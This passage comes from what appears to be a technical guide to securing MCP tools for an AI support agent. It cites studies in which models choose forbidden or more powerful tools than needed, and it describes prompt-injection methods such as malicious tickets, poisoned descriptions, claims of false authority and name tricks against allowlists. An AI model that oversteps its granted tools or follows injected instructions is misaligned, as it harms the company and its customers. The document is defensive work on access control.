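| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
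| The new schema may allow something the approved one didn't | 645 |
| Some calls that used to be valid may no longer be | 617 |

Of the 2,004 requests under the strictest rule, 807 concerned only a description or title. Popular third-party servers caused about eight requests per update, while the official servers caused one for every three updates.

The third rule is SchemaCaps, proposed by Ameur and colleagues. Under this rule, the host would ask for approval again if the ticket server raised the maximum amount in `refund_customer` from $100 to $1,000, but would silently accept a reduction to $50. The fourth rule leads to about as many approval requests but is much less useful, because an update that adds new powers usually leaves old calls valid. Under the fourth rule, the host would have silently accepted 412 updates that allowed new inputs or values. At least 76 of these added or widened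 an input that affects something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs.

But SchemaCaps ignores descriptions, so it would let a poisoned one through. That is less dangerous if the company has replaced the server's descriptions, since the model never sees the new text. Someone should still read the new text, because a changed description can be the only sign of a real change, as with `create_draft`.

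Frequent requests can also lead people to approve changes without reading them. Ameur and colleagues warn that this could happen even with 645 questions in 21 months, though they didn't test it with users. A host can reduce the risk by showing only what changed and grouping all of a server's changes into one review. For the releases in their study, grouping would have produced at most 565 reviews instead of 2,004 separate requests. A company can also send these reviews to an administrator, who has more time to read them than an employee in the middle of a task.

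Few products request approval again when an approved tool changes. In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined what eight clients, development kits and scanners do when an approved tool's schema starts to allow more. None of the six whose behavior they could determine requested approval again. Visual Studio Code, for example, ties approvals to an identifier based on the tool's name, so they remain valid after the schema changes. They couldn't determine what the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, do. Vercel's AI SDK can report any changed definition, but only if the developer turns this on. The scanner mcp-scan has since dropped pinning.

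The support company would therefore probably have to add pinning itself, for example in a gateway. It has only seven tools, so it can apply the strictest rule and have an administrator review every change. It should also pin the two servers' addresses. Neither measure would reveal a change in how the vendors' servers handle a refund or a draft if the tool definitions stayed the same, so the company also needs to limit what each call can do.

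## Choosing which tools the model sees

The support company now has seven approved tool definitions, and pinning will detect any change to their text. But approval only means that a reviewer found nothing wrong with a definition. `delete_everything` can pass review because its description is accurate. The policy filter decides separately whether the support agent should have that tool, before the model sees the list.

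### The filter as a function

The filter takes four inputs and returns the set of tools that the model may see:

```text
visible = F(agent, user, task, discovered)     with visible ⊆ discovered
```

Here `discovered` contains the tools that passed the earlier checks. The condition on the right means the filter can remove tools but never add them.

The agent is an input to the policy because a company may connect several agents to the same servers. A billing agent might need `refund_customer` while the support agent doesn't. The user is also an input because the agent acts on the user's behalf. An employee who isn't allowed to issue refunds shouldn't be able to issue them through an agent that is, so the model should see a tool only if the policy permits it for both the agent and the user. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, describe a commercial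 gateway from their company, Arcade, that checks both.

The task can narrow the list further. It's safest to do this as a separate step:

```text
allowed = { t in discovered : the policy permits t for this agent and this user }
visible = { t in allowed    : t is useful for this task }
```

A mistake in `allowed` can give the agent a permission it shouldn't have, while one in `visible` can hide a useful tool but can't expose a forbidden one.

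### Allowlists and defaults

The simplest policy is an allowlist of tool names for each agent. The support agent's allowlist would contain the two `search` tools, `list_labels`, `read_ticket` and `create_draft`, and the filter would hide everything else.

A denylist that contains `delete_everything` and `refund_customer` would show the same five tools today. The two lists would give different results if the mail vendor added a tool that forwards the whole mailbox, or renamed `delete_everything`. Pinning would hold back the new or renamed tool until someone approved it, but then every agent whose denylist didn't include it would have it. An allowlist hides the tool from an agent until someone decides that the agent needs it.

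Commercial and open-source gateways support both kinds of list, but their defaults differ in ways that are easy to get wrong. The table compares three gateways, based on MuleSoft's *MCP Global Access Policy*, Zuplo's *Capability filtering* and *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway*, a guide by the software architect Peter Jausovec.

| What the administrator wrote | MuleSoft | agentgateway | Zuplo |
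|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not possible, since the policy needs at least one rule | Shows every tool | Shows every tool |
| Only rules that block tools | Shows every other tool | Shows every other tool | Has no blocking rules |
| Rules that allow tools | Shows only matching tools | Shows only matching tools | Shows only listed tools |

In MuleSoft's gateway and agentgateway, a blocking rule overrides an allowing one. Zuplo's gateway lets every tool through if the administrator leaves out the list of tools, but none if the list is present and empty. According to Zuplo, confusing the two is the most common reason customers ask why a client can still see a tool.

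Some gateways accept patterns as well as exact names. MuleSoft's documentation includes an example that allows every tool whose name starts with `get_`. This is convenient, but the server's operator chooses the tool names and can get a new tool through the filter by starting its name with `get_`. Zuplo's gateway accepts exact names only. If the operator renames a permitted tool, there is no security problem, but the agent loses the tool until an administrator updates the list.

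### Roles and labels

Maintaining a separate list of tool names for every agent becomes tedious as agents and tools multiply. An administrator can instead define a role, which is a named set of permissions, and give it to several agents or people at once. In one of Jausovec's configurations, everyone can see the tools on a documentation server, but only callers whose login token contains the role `sre` (site reliability engineer) can see the tools on an operations server.

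Attribute-based access control (ABAC) compares labels on the requester with labels on the resource. The company labels each tool with the kinds of access it involves, and each role has a set of permitted labels. When the company approves a new tool, it only has to label the tool, and the existing roles determine which agents see it. But one wrong label can expose a tool to every agent whose role permits that label.

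The labels therefore have to come from the company or someone it trusts, not from the server's own annotations. The company should store the labels with the approved definition and review them whenever the definition's hash changes.

A language model could draft the labels for a large catalog. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 3,264 tools as "read", "write" or "administer" from their names and descriptions. An independent rater classified 150 of the tools and agreed with the model on 82% of them. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the model had chosen "write" and the rater had chosen "administer".

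That direction is dangerous for a filter because a role with permission to write would then see tools meant for administrators. The tools in this experiment also had honest descriptions, whereas the operator of a real server could write a description that tries to persuade the model to label a tool harmless. It is reasonable to have a model draft the labels, but a person should check them for any tool that can do serious damage.

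### Filtering the seven tools

Suppose the support agent's role permits three labels: `mail-read`, `mail-draft` and `ticket-read`. The company has given `refund_customer` two labels, because the tool reads a ticket and then pays out money. The filter could use either of two rules. Writing L(t) for the labels on tool t and P for the permitted labels, they are:

```text
Any-label rule:     show t if L(t) ∩ P ≠ ∅
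Every-label rule:   show t if L(t) ⊆ P and L(t) ≠ ∅
```

Under the any-label rule, one permitted label is enough. Under the every-label rule, the role must permit all of the tool's labels.

| Tool | Labels | Any-label rule | Every-label rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail `search` | `mail-read` | Shown | Shown |
| `list_labels` | `mail-read` | Shown | Shown |
| `create_draft` | `mail-draft` | Shown | Shown |
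| `delete_everything` | `mail-delete` | Hidden | Hidden |
| Ticket `search` | `ticket-read` | Shown | Shown |
| `read_ticket` | `ticket-read` | Shown | Shown |
| `refund_customer` | `ticket-read`, `payments` | **Shown** | Hidden |

The any-label rule shows six tools, including the refund tool, even though the role has no permission for payments. The every-label rule shows five. The filter should use the every-label rule when labels stand for permissions that a tool requires. The any-label rule would make sense if labels were topics, because an agent working on tickets could then find everything related to tickets.

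The second condition of that rule, L(t) ≠ ∅, excludes tools that nobody has labeled. The empty set is a subset of every set, so without this condition an unlabeled tool would pass the filter for every role.

Some published systems use the any-label rule. The gateway in *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) returns a tool if any of its labels is in the agent's permitted set. The tools in Uppala's experiments appear to have had one label each, in which case the two rules give the same result. *TRACE* (2026), a method for training models to find a company's tools, also excludes a tool only if it shares no permission with the user. It puts this rule in a prompt and relies on a language model to apply it.

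### What models do with forbidden tools they can see

A company could skip the filter and instead tell the model which tools it may use. Uppala tested how well this works. The experiment used a registry of 507 tools in MCP format, modeled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and 200 requests written by hand to tempt an agent into using a tool from outside its area. There were 50 requests of each of four types:

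- a direct request for the forbidden operation
- a request that only implied it
- a claim of special authority, such as a message from a supposed CFO demanding an urgent refund
- a harmless first step followed by a forbidden second one

For each request, the model received between 71 and 182 tools from the permitted and forbidden areas. In the first condition, it had no guidance about which were which. In the second, its system prompt listed the permitted tools by name and prohibited all others. In the third, the gateway removed the forbidden tools. The models chose a forbidden tool in the following shares of the requests:

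| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract confuses the first two columns. It gives 48% to 68% as the rate at which models choose unauthorized tools even when told not to, but that range comes from the condition without guidance. Models in that condition had no information about which tools were forbidden, so choosing one because the user's request called for it was not misbehavior. The paper's most striking figure, that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool for 96% of the requests that claimed special authority, also comes from that condition. With the written allowlist, the rate fell to 22%.

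The second column is the real test of instructions, and it shows that a written allowlist helps some models a lot and others very little. With the allowlist, Qwen chose a forbidden tool in 58% of the requests that only implied the forbidden operation, slightly more than the 52% with no guidance. These rates may overstate the problem because the main test required a tool call every time, so the models couldn't decline. All three models are also small or old by current standards, and Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt.

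The zeros in the third column follow from the design, since a model can't select a tool that isn't in its list. They don't show that the gateway resisted 200 attacks. The guarantee depends on correct labels and a trustworthy registry, and Uppala states that the gateway doesn't protect against malicious tool descriptions.

A second experiment let the models decide whether to call a tool. It measured how often they completed 140 ordinary requests that they were allowed to carry out:

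| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

Hiding tools helped Llama and hardly affected Haiku, which did badly in all three conditions. Qwen's success rate fell by 12.1 percentage points, or 17 of the 140 requests, compared with the written allowlist. The gateway never blocked a permitted call, so Uppala attributes these differences to the change in the tool list the model saw.

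On another 100 requests, which no permitted tool could satisfy, Qwen made no call in 35% of cases with the written allowlist and in 86% with the forbidden tools hidden. The shorter list seems to have made Qwen less likely to call any tool, which may explain the earlier result. This helps when no permitted tool fits, but it can also keep an agent from calling a tool it needs, so a company should test its agent on ordinary work after adding a filter.

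Llama had the opposite problem. Even with the forbidden tools hidden, it called some other tool for 71 of the 100 impossible requests. A support agent that does this without access to `refund_customer` might answer a refund request by drafting an email that promises the refund. The host can reduce the risk by telling the model that it may lack a tool for some requests and should hand those cases to a person.

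On a single machine, the gateway took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce a filtered list of tools, and 99% of requests took 4.4 milliseconds or less. Most of that time was spent on a database lookup. A language model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay. A busy gateway on a real network would be slower.

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Their company sells Skilder, a server that groups tools into roles. In one scenario, a user received ordinary support and then pressed the agent to delete some accounts, claiming that a manager had approved it verbally. When the models saw every tool, they refused or escalated the request without deleting the accounts in 35 of 60 trials (58.3%).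 When Skilder limited the session to the support role, they did so in every trial.

A system of several specialized agents also scored 100% once the researchers blocked access to the administrative agent, so the benefit came from removing the tools, not from Skilder in particular. The researchers ran all of these tests on a simulation of Skilder's access checks.

In Skilder, the model starts with a short catalog of roles and requests a role to unlock its tools. It can add a second role mid-conversation. If the catalog contained every role, a malicious ticket could cause the model to request the administrator role. Skilder prevents this by fixing the available roles when the session starts, and this limit is the actual access control. Some of the weaker models failed ordinary tasks because they had trouble with the extra steps of requesting roles.

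### Where the filter runs

A host, a gateway or the server itself can filter the list, and each has different information:

| Where | What it knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The user, the task and the tools of all connected servers | Every host needs its own settings |
| Gateway | The caller's identity and the tools of all servers behind it | Doesn't see connections that bypass it |
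| Server | What the caller's credential permits | The company relies on the server's operator |

The **host** has the most information for filtering tools and is the last point before they reach the model. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` parameter filters them here. But a company whose employees use three different hosts has to maintain the policy in three places, and not every host offers the same controls. When the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reviewed tool annotations in a 2026 blog post, no MCP client let users filter tools by them.

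**In a gateway.** A gateway applies one policy to every host that connects through it. A company can make all its hosts connect this way by putting only the gateway's address on each host's server allowlist. An administrator should also check which messages the gateway can read. Zuplo's filter works only on ordinary JSON responses, so a streamed tool list would reach the model unfiltered, though the gateway would still block calls to the tools it was meant to hide. MuleSoft's filter handles both formats, but its documentation lists support only for MCP versions up to 2025-06-18, at least two revisions behind the current one.

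A gateway that serves several users must also keep their cached tool lists separate, or one agent could receive a list filtered for another. The Model Context Protocol project's Python SDK separates private lists by giving each user a label, and its documentation advises taking that label from a verified credential, never from data in the request. The label can't change during the client object's lifetime, so the host needs a new client if someone logs in with a different account.

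**At the server.** MCP allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's credential permits. GitHub's MCP server shows how uneven this can be in practice. GitHub (2026) explained in January that the server's behavior depends on the type of credential:

- With a classic personal access token, the server looks up the token's permissions and hides the tools that need more.
- With the newer fine-grained token, it shows every tool, and GitHub's underlying service refuses calls that the token doesn't permit.
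- With an OAuth login, it requests additional permission when a call needs it.

The fine-grained token is as safe as the classic one in that forbidden calls still fail. But the model reads all the tool definitions, which uses tokens, and may waste time on calls that can't succeed. A company that wants a short tool list therefore can't assume that a limited token will produce one.

A server's permissions can also be too coarse for the company's policy. If the mail vendor offers a single permission for all changes to the mailbox, the server can't show `create_draft` while hiding `delete_everything`. The support company can make that distinction in its own gateway or host, so it should filter there and not rely on filtering by the vendors.

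### GitHub's read-only mode

GitHub's server also lets users filter its tools. GitHub (2025) showed a configuration file for Visual Studio Code that names two tools, one for reading files and one for reading issues. The host's file lists the names, but the server does the filtering. Anyone who can edit the file can change the selection, so the filter is useful for shortening the tool list of one's own agent but not for restricting someone else's agent.

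Read-only mode removes every tool that changes anything. A user can turn it on with a URL ending in `/readonly`, an HTTP header or a startup option, according to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*. It overrides all other settings, as Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) points out, so a tool that writes data stays hidden even if the configuration requests it by name.

About 17% of users have turned on the read-only filter, according to the Model Context Protocol project's blog post. The figure doesn't measure how many of the others limit their agents in another way, such as with a restricted token. Most users leave the filter off even though it takes one setting and requires no labels, so companies that want employees' agents to be read-only should probably set it centrally.

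Read-only mode is too restrictive for many useful agents. On the support company's tools, an equivalent setting would leave only the two `search` tools, `list_labels` and `read_ticket`. The agent could look up a customer's problem but not draft a reply. GitHub handles this in its own automated workflows by splitting the work. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, describes a setup in which the agent's MCP server is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes, and a gateway's allowlist controls which tools the agent sees.

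### Narrowing the list to the task

A role has to cover everything an agent does, so it usually permits more than any one task needs. If a customer only asks for a ticket's status, the support agent doesn't need `create_draft`.

Listing tools with more power than a task needs is risky because models don't reliably choose the weakest tool that will do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, which tests this in 544 scenarios. Each scenario offers six tools that can all complete the task, three ordinary and three with more power than necessary, such as one that writes directly to an employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call to the same tool succeeds.

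Parkinson and colleagues ran these scenarios on eight models to see whether visible labels would help. They added a note to each description with the tool's class and a "privilege cost" from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry before switching to a stronger one. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, were:

| What the model received | Used a stronger tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished without a stronger tool |
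|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the model's choice of a stronger tool. It tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used the stronger one. Labels and the instruction together worked much better, but this model still used an unnecessary tool in 39.3% of scenarios, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2 under the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool, but it often gave up after the errors and finished few of the tasks.

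These models were all permitted to use the stronger tools, so a role-based filter wouldn't have stopped them, but narrowing the list by task would have. The company could define a few task types, each with its own subset of the role's tools, and assign the type based on which form or queue an employee chooses. If a model chose the type after reading the ticket, the ticket's author could influence the choice. The damage would be limited, though, because the subset can't contain tools the role forbids.

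### Tool search

Fixed task types don't work well for a general assistant with hundreds of tools. Tool search, which hosts such as Claude Code use, suits it better because the model finds and loads tools as it needs them.

The main benefit of tool search is a smaller context. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, gives the example of an agent with more than 50 MCP tools, whose definitions took up about 72,000 tokens. Its context totaled about 77,000 tokens before any work began, compared with about 8,700 with tool search. Daniel Vaughan's *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a smaller saving of 47%, with no loss of accuracy, on 250 tasks with 36 servers connected. GitHub now turns tool search on by default in the command-line version of Copilot, where it activates on any supported model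 once the user has connected enough tools.

A shorter list can also help the model choose correctly. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documentation, accuracy starts to fall at 30 to 50 tools. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 gained less because it already handled the long list better, so current models may gain even less. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested requests written in the style of different users against 2,800 tools and found that models built for efficiency got steadily worse as the list grew. Above 2,000 tools, searching by meaning clearly beat both keyword search and giving the model the full list.

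Partee and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on token use, for their own product. The definitions of the roughly 8,200 tools in Arcade's catalog would take up 1.76 million tokens. The agent instead receives three fixed tools, which let it search the catalog, run a tool it has found and list the available applications. To measure the savings, the researchers compared search with a fixed list of 100 tools on multistep office tasks.

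In 304 of 327 sessions with the coding agent Codex, the first search returned every tool the task required. Agents completed about as many tasks with search as with the fixed list. Search reduced input tokens by 17% in Codex and 40% in Claude Code, but part of Claude Code's reduction came from another feature, which kept long tool results out of the conversation. Total cost fell by 5.5% in Codex, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and by 21.8% in Claude Code.

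Search can also add more input than it saves, because every search adds a turn in which the model processes the conversation again. Codex sessions with three searches used about 32% more input than sessions with the fixed list. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools, so the support company, with five visible tools, has no reason to use search.

A fixed set of search tools also fits MCP's rules. A gateway is a server to the host, and a server's tool list must not change as a side effect of earlier requests. A gateway therefore can't respond to a call by adding tools to its list for that connection, but it can return their definitions as search results, as Arcade's does.

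### Why a relevance ranking is not an authorization rule

Tool search leaves most tool definitions out of the context, but it ranks tools by how well they match a request, so it can't serve as a policy filter. A forbidden tool can be the best match, as `delete_everything` is for a request to clear out old mail.

The ranking also depends on text that the server's operator wrote. Anthropic's search covers the names and descriptions of tools and their inputs, so an operator can add words that make a tool appear in more searches. The model can also reach any deferred tool with a query, because the default of five results per search can be raised to 10,000 and the number of searches is not limited.

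Adding risk to the ranking doesn't make it an access rule either. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) describes an optional filter that accepts at most one higher-risk tool and at most two tools with several sensitive permissions from the ranked list. If this leaves too few tools, the system fills the remaining places with tools it had skipped. Refilling the list makes sense in an experiment that compares lists of equal length, but an access rule must be able to return a short or empty list.

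*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) puts the steps in a safer order. It first defines the set of actions from which the ranking may choose:

```text
A(x, P) = { a in C(x) : Auth(P, a) = 1 } ∪ { ⊥ }
```

Here x is the request, C(x) is the set of candidate actions for it, and P is a trusted record of current permissions. Auth(P, a) equals 1 if those permissions allow action a, and ⊥ means doing nothing. The ranking must give zero probability to everything outside the permitted set, however relevant it is. An action is a complete call, including the records it affects, so the same test could allow a tool for one customer's data and refuse it for another's.

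Being able to choose no tool also matters, because a model without that option, as in Uppala's main test, has to pick an unsuitable tool when none is suitable. If the support agent's host applied the formula to the request about old mail, it would exclude `delete_everything` before the ranking began. The model could still search the mailbox or tell the customer that it can't delete messages.

Hosts can get the same result from existing tool search by controlling what goes into the catalog. Anthropic's search covers only the definitions in the host's request, and Arcade's ranks only tools on the gateway's allowlist. To hide a tool such as `delete_everything` from Anthropic's search, the host has to leave it out of the request, because the host still sends the full definition of a tool marked for deferred loading and the model can find it.

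## Checking each call against the agent's permissions

The policy filter hides `delete_everything` and `refund_customer` from the support agent's model, but both tools still exist on their servers. The model generates text, so it can still output the name of a hidden tool. The name may come from the vendor's public documentation or from a customer's ticket. If the host forwards calls without checking them, the mail server will accept a call to `delete_everything` as valid and empty the mailbox.

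A tool the agent needs can do harm if the model fills in the wrong inputs. A malicious ticket could get the model to call `create_draft` with a stranger's address and another customer's messages. The filter can't prevent this because it allows or blocks the whole tool before the model chooses any inputs.

A call-time check, made outside the model before the client sends anything, covers both cases.

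### The order of the checks

A host or gateway can process each call as follows. If a step fails, it refuses the call and goes straight to the log.

1. Find the exact tool. Look up the name among the local names, which gives one server and one tool. Don't trim spaces, change capitals or guess the closest match.
2. Check that the agent and the user have permission for this tool now, and that its definition is still the approved one. The model may be working from a list that the host built an hour ago.
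3. Check the inputs, first against the tool's schema and then against the company's own limits.
4. Ask a person, if the policy requires approval for this call.
5. Send the call with exactly the inputs that passed.
6. Log the decision and the reason for it.

Approval comes after the automatic checks so that nobody has to review a call the rules would refuse. If approval takes a while, the host should repeat the second step before sending the call.

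With the server's identifier at the start of each local name, some calls by the support agent would turn out like this:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `ticket_read_ticket` for ticket 4127 | Sent |
| `search` for "late delivery" | Refused at step 1, because no tool has that local name |
| `mail_delete_everything` | Refused at step 2, because the agent has no permission for it |
| `mail_create_draft` to an unknown address | Refused at step 3, because of a limit on recipients |

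The log should include refused calls, because repeated attempts to reach a hidden tool may be the first sign of a malicious ticket. It should also record whom the agent was acting for and link all the calls made for one task, so that an investigator can follow them in order. Full inputs and results often contain customers' data, so logging only a summary may be safer for some tools.

### Testing an exact-match allowlist

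Besides checking servers' signed statements, Metere's system keeps a list of permitted tools for each server. It refuses any tool that isn't on the list, even if the server offers it, and any call to a server that has no list. It also repeats the server's clearance check on every call.

Metere tested this allowlist, which permitted only two names, with 31 names designed to get past it. Some added a second command to a permitted name, and others changed its capitals, inserted spaces or invisible characters, or used look-alike letters. The host refused all 31, and a counter in the simulated network connection stayed at zero, so no refused call got out. Metere calls the set handwritten, although a language model composed the names.

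In a larger test, Llama 3.2 generated 47,945 names, of which 27,025 were distinct. The host refused every one, again with no network traffic. Nearly half of the names fit none of Metere's categories of trick, 9,012 used spaces or control characters, and only 42 changed the capitalization of a permitted name.

We should expect these results from exact matching. The host permits a name only if it is identical to one on the list, and the test counted only names that were not. Even a cleverer evasion is still a different string, so each refusal after the first adds almost no evidence.

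The tests are still useful for finding programming mistakes, such as stripping spaces before comparing names or sending a call before checking it. In JavaScript, a careless lookup can also treat built-in names such as `constructor` as being on the list, and `constructor` was one of Metere's 31 names. The host also behaved correctly with Google's real Gmail server, sending a permitted call and refusing an unlisted one before contacting the server.

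These tests don't cover what a model can do with the permitted tools. For example, a call that creates a draft to an attacker's address passes the check if `create_draft` is on the allowlist. The tests also can't show that an administrator put the right tools on the list, or that every call goes through the check. Metere leaves misuse of permitted tools and the content of calls to other controls.

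### A rule for `create_draft`

To limit what a permitted tool can do, the company needs rules about its inputs. The support company could restrict drafts like this:

```text
allow    create_draft on the mail server
when     "to" is exactly the customer's address on file for this ticket,
         or exactly returns@example.com
and      the call has no inputs except "to" and "body"
```

otherwise refuse, and tell the model:
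         "Recipient not allowed. Pass this case to a person."
```

The host has to get the customer's address from a trusted record. If it took the address from the text of the ticket, whoever wrote the ticket could choose the recipient. The rule compares whole addresses because patterns are easy to get wrong. For example, a pattern that only looks for `@example.com` somewhere in the input would also accept an address at `example.com.attacker.test`. The condition about other inputs keeps the model from using a blind-copy field that the vendor might add later.

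This rule stops a draft to a stranger, but the author of a malicious ticket may be the customer on file. A draft to that customer containing someone else's messages would pass, because the recipient is permitted. Stopping it requires a rule about data moving between tools, or a person who reads the draft carefully before sending it.

### Who writes the rules

Writing such rules by hand is manageable for seven tools but not for a general assistant that handles many kinds of request. Three designs differ in who sets the rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write most of them. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure extension of MCP in which the organization sets the policy. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) relies on experts to write the rules.

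| | Progent | SMCP | ToolGuardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule | Allows or forbids a tool when its inputs meet certain conditions | Permits or denies a call based on the caller, the user, the risk and the data | Denies a call when certain facts about the tool and the task hold together |
| Its author | A language model for each task, plus people for fixed rules | The organization | Security experts |
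| Effect on attacks | Success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another | No measurements | Correct decision in all 20 test scenarios |
| Effect on useful work | Little change | No measurements | Restricted or rejected every harmless tool during vetting |

### Progent

The difficulty with letting a model write the rules is that a prompt injection could persuade it to write bad ones. Shi and colleagues handle this by letting the model remove permissions freely but not add them:

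1. Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. Progent checks each call against the policy. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After each call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change. It makes this decision without seeing the call's result. If it decides yes, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
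4. A solver (a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once) searches for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If no such call exists, Progent adopts the new policy. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent adopts a change automatically only when A(new) ⊆ A(old).

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to answer ticket 4127. The first policy might let `create_draft` use any recipient. Once the agent has looked up the customer, the model can limit the tool to that customer's address, and Progent accepts the change automatically. If text in the ticket then leads the model to add a second address, the solver detects that the change would permit a new call, and Progent requires approval. The solver compares the two sets of rules without interpreting the ticket, so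 instructions in the ticket can't change how it makes the comparison.

People can also write fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these first, so the model's policy can't allow a call that a fixed rule forbids. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an explanation to the model. In the experiments it returned an explanation, so the agent could continue with the rest of the task.

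Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks in which tool results contain hidden malicious instructions. They used GPT-4o to run the agent and write the policies, and approved every requested expansion to imitate a careless user. Only 1.0% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. Without later changes, the first policy still reduced the rate to 2.5%, probably because many requests make clear from the start which tools the agent will need.

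Progent also outperformed a filter that has a model choose the necessary tools at the start and removes the others. With that filter, more attacks got through and the agent completed less useful work, because the filter ignores inputs and can only allow or remove a whole tool. This is good evidence for checking inputs as well as filtering the tool list.

On ASB, most attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate to zero, which suggests that the model lacked information a person at the company would have about which tools to trust.

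Newer models are at lower risk even without Progent. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. That model is now old, so the benefit for a current model could be even smaller. Three attacks aimed at the policy-writing model raised the success rate only slightly.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. For example, Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a particular hotel, since the user wanted to book a hotel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that malicious tool results could cause an update to loosen them. The second objection appears to concern an earlier version, because the solver now catches any loosening, but it still applies if the user approves everything.

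### SMCP and ToolGuardian

Hou and colleagues base decisions more on a call's circumstances than on its inputs. Each call includes the agent's identity, the chain of people and agents that delegated the task, a risk level and the sensitivity of the data. A policy might permit a sensitive tool only if the risk is below medium and the delegation chain includes a verified person.

The policy engine can also permit a call with conditions, such as hiding personal details or limiting how often the agent may repeat it. For the support agent, it might permit `read_ticket` but remove payment details from the result. A rule that could only allow or deny the call would either expose those details or hide the whole ticket.

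SMCP is a design illustrated with a worked example, so its effect on attacks is unknown. It also needs servers to cooperate, because the tool's operator sends each request to the policy engine and carries out the decision. The support company could apply similar rules in its own gateway without waiting for its vendors.

Ravindran and Deochake write ToolGuardian's rules in a logic language. One example rule denies any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The facts about each tool come from its description, from watching it run in a test environment, and from its source code when available. ToolGuardian uses these facts to decide both whether to admit a tool and whether a particular call fits the current task.

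The test of the first decision used eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions. At its most accurate setting, ToolGuardian rejected six of the malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, which counts as 88% accuracy. But it put the other two malicious tools and all eight harmless ones in the same category, "admit with restrictions". When it also analyzed source code, it rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones, and restricted the rest. In both settings, an administrator would have had to overrule ToolGuardian to give any harmless tool full access.

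ToolGuardian decided all 20 call scenarios correctly, as did ordinary program code and a language model given the same complete rules. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software follows its specification. Removing the explicit rules from the language model's prompt lowered its score to 15 out of 20, so the content of the rules evidently mattered more than the language they were in.

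Handwritten rules like the one for `create_draft` are enough for the support company. Using a model to write policies becomes worthwhile when employees give an agent very different tasks. Even then, fixed rules should cover anything as damaging as `delete_everything`.

### How long a permission should last

Suppose a supervisor lets the support agent refund $40 for ticket 4127. If the permission lasts for the rest of the session, a malicious ticket could exploit it an hour later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes this problem and presents PORTICO, a system designed to end permissions once they have served their purpose.

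In PORTICO, which is for coding agents, a task contract lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, and which events end each temporary permission. When PORTICO grants a request, it creates a handle, a reference that works only for a particular resource, such as a file, and a particular kind of action. The model must use the handle in its calls. When the ending event occurs, such as a test passing, PORTICO removes the handle and rejects any later call that uses it. The model can't extend or end a permission by writing that it has finished, because only events from trusted software or an authenticated person count.

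Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never ended them. Both versions completed the task in all 10 runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs and the other version allowed it in all 10.

In another six cases, the model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old permission to write a file, change a code repository or contact an outside address. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, but all six succeeded when permissions didn't expire. Like the results for the exact-match allowlist, these follow from the design, since a deleted handle can't work. They show that the mechanism works but not how often a real agent would misuse an old permission.

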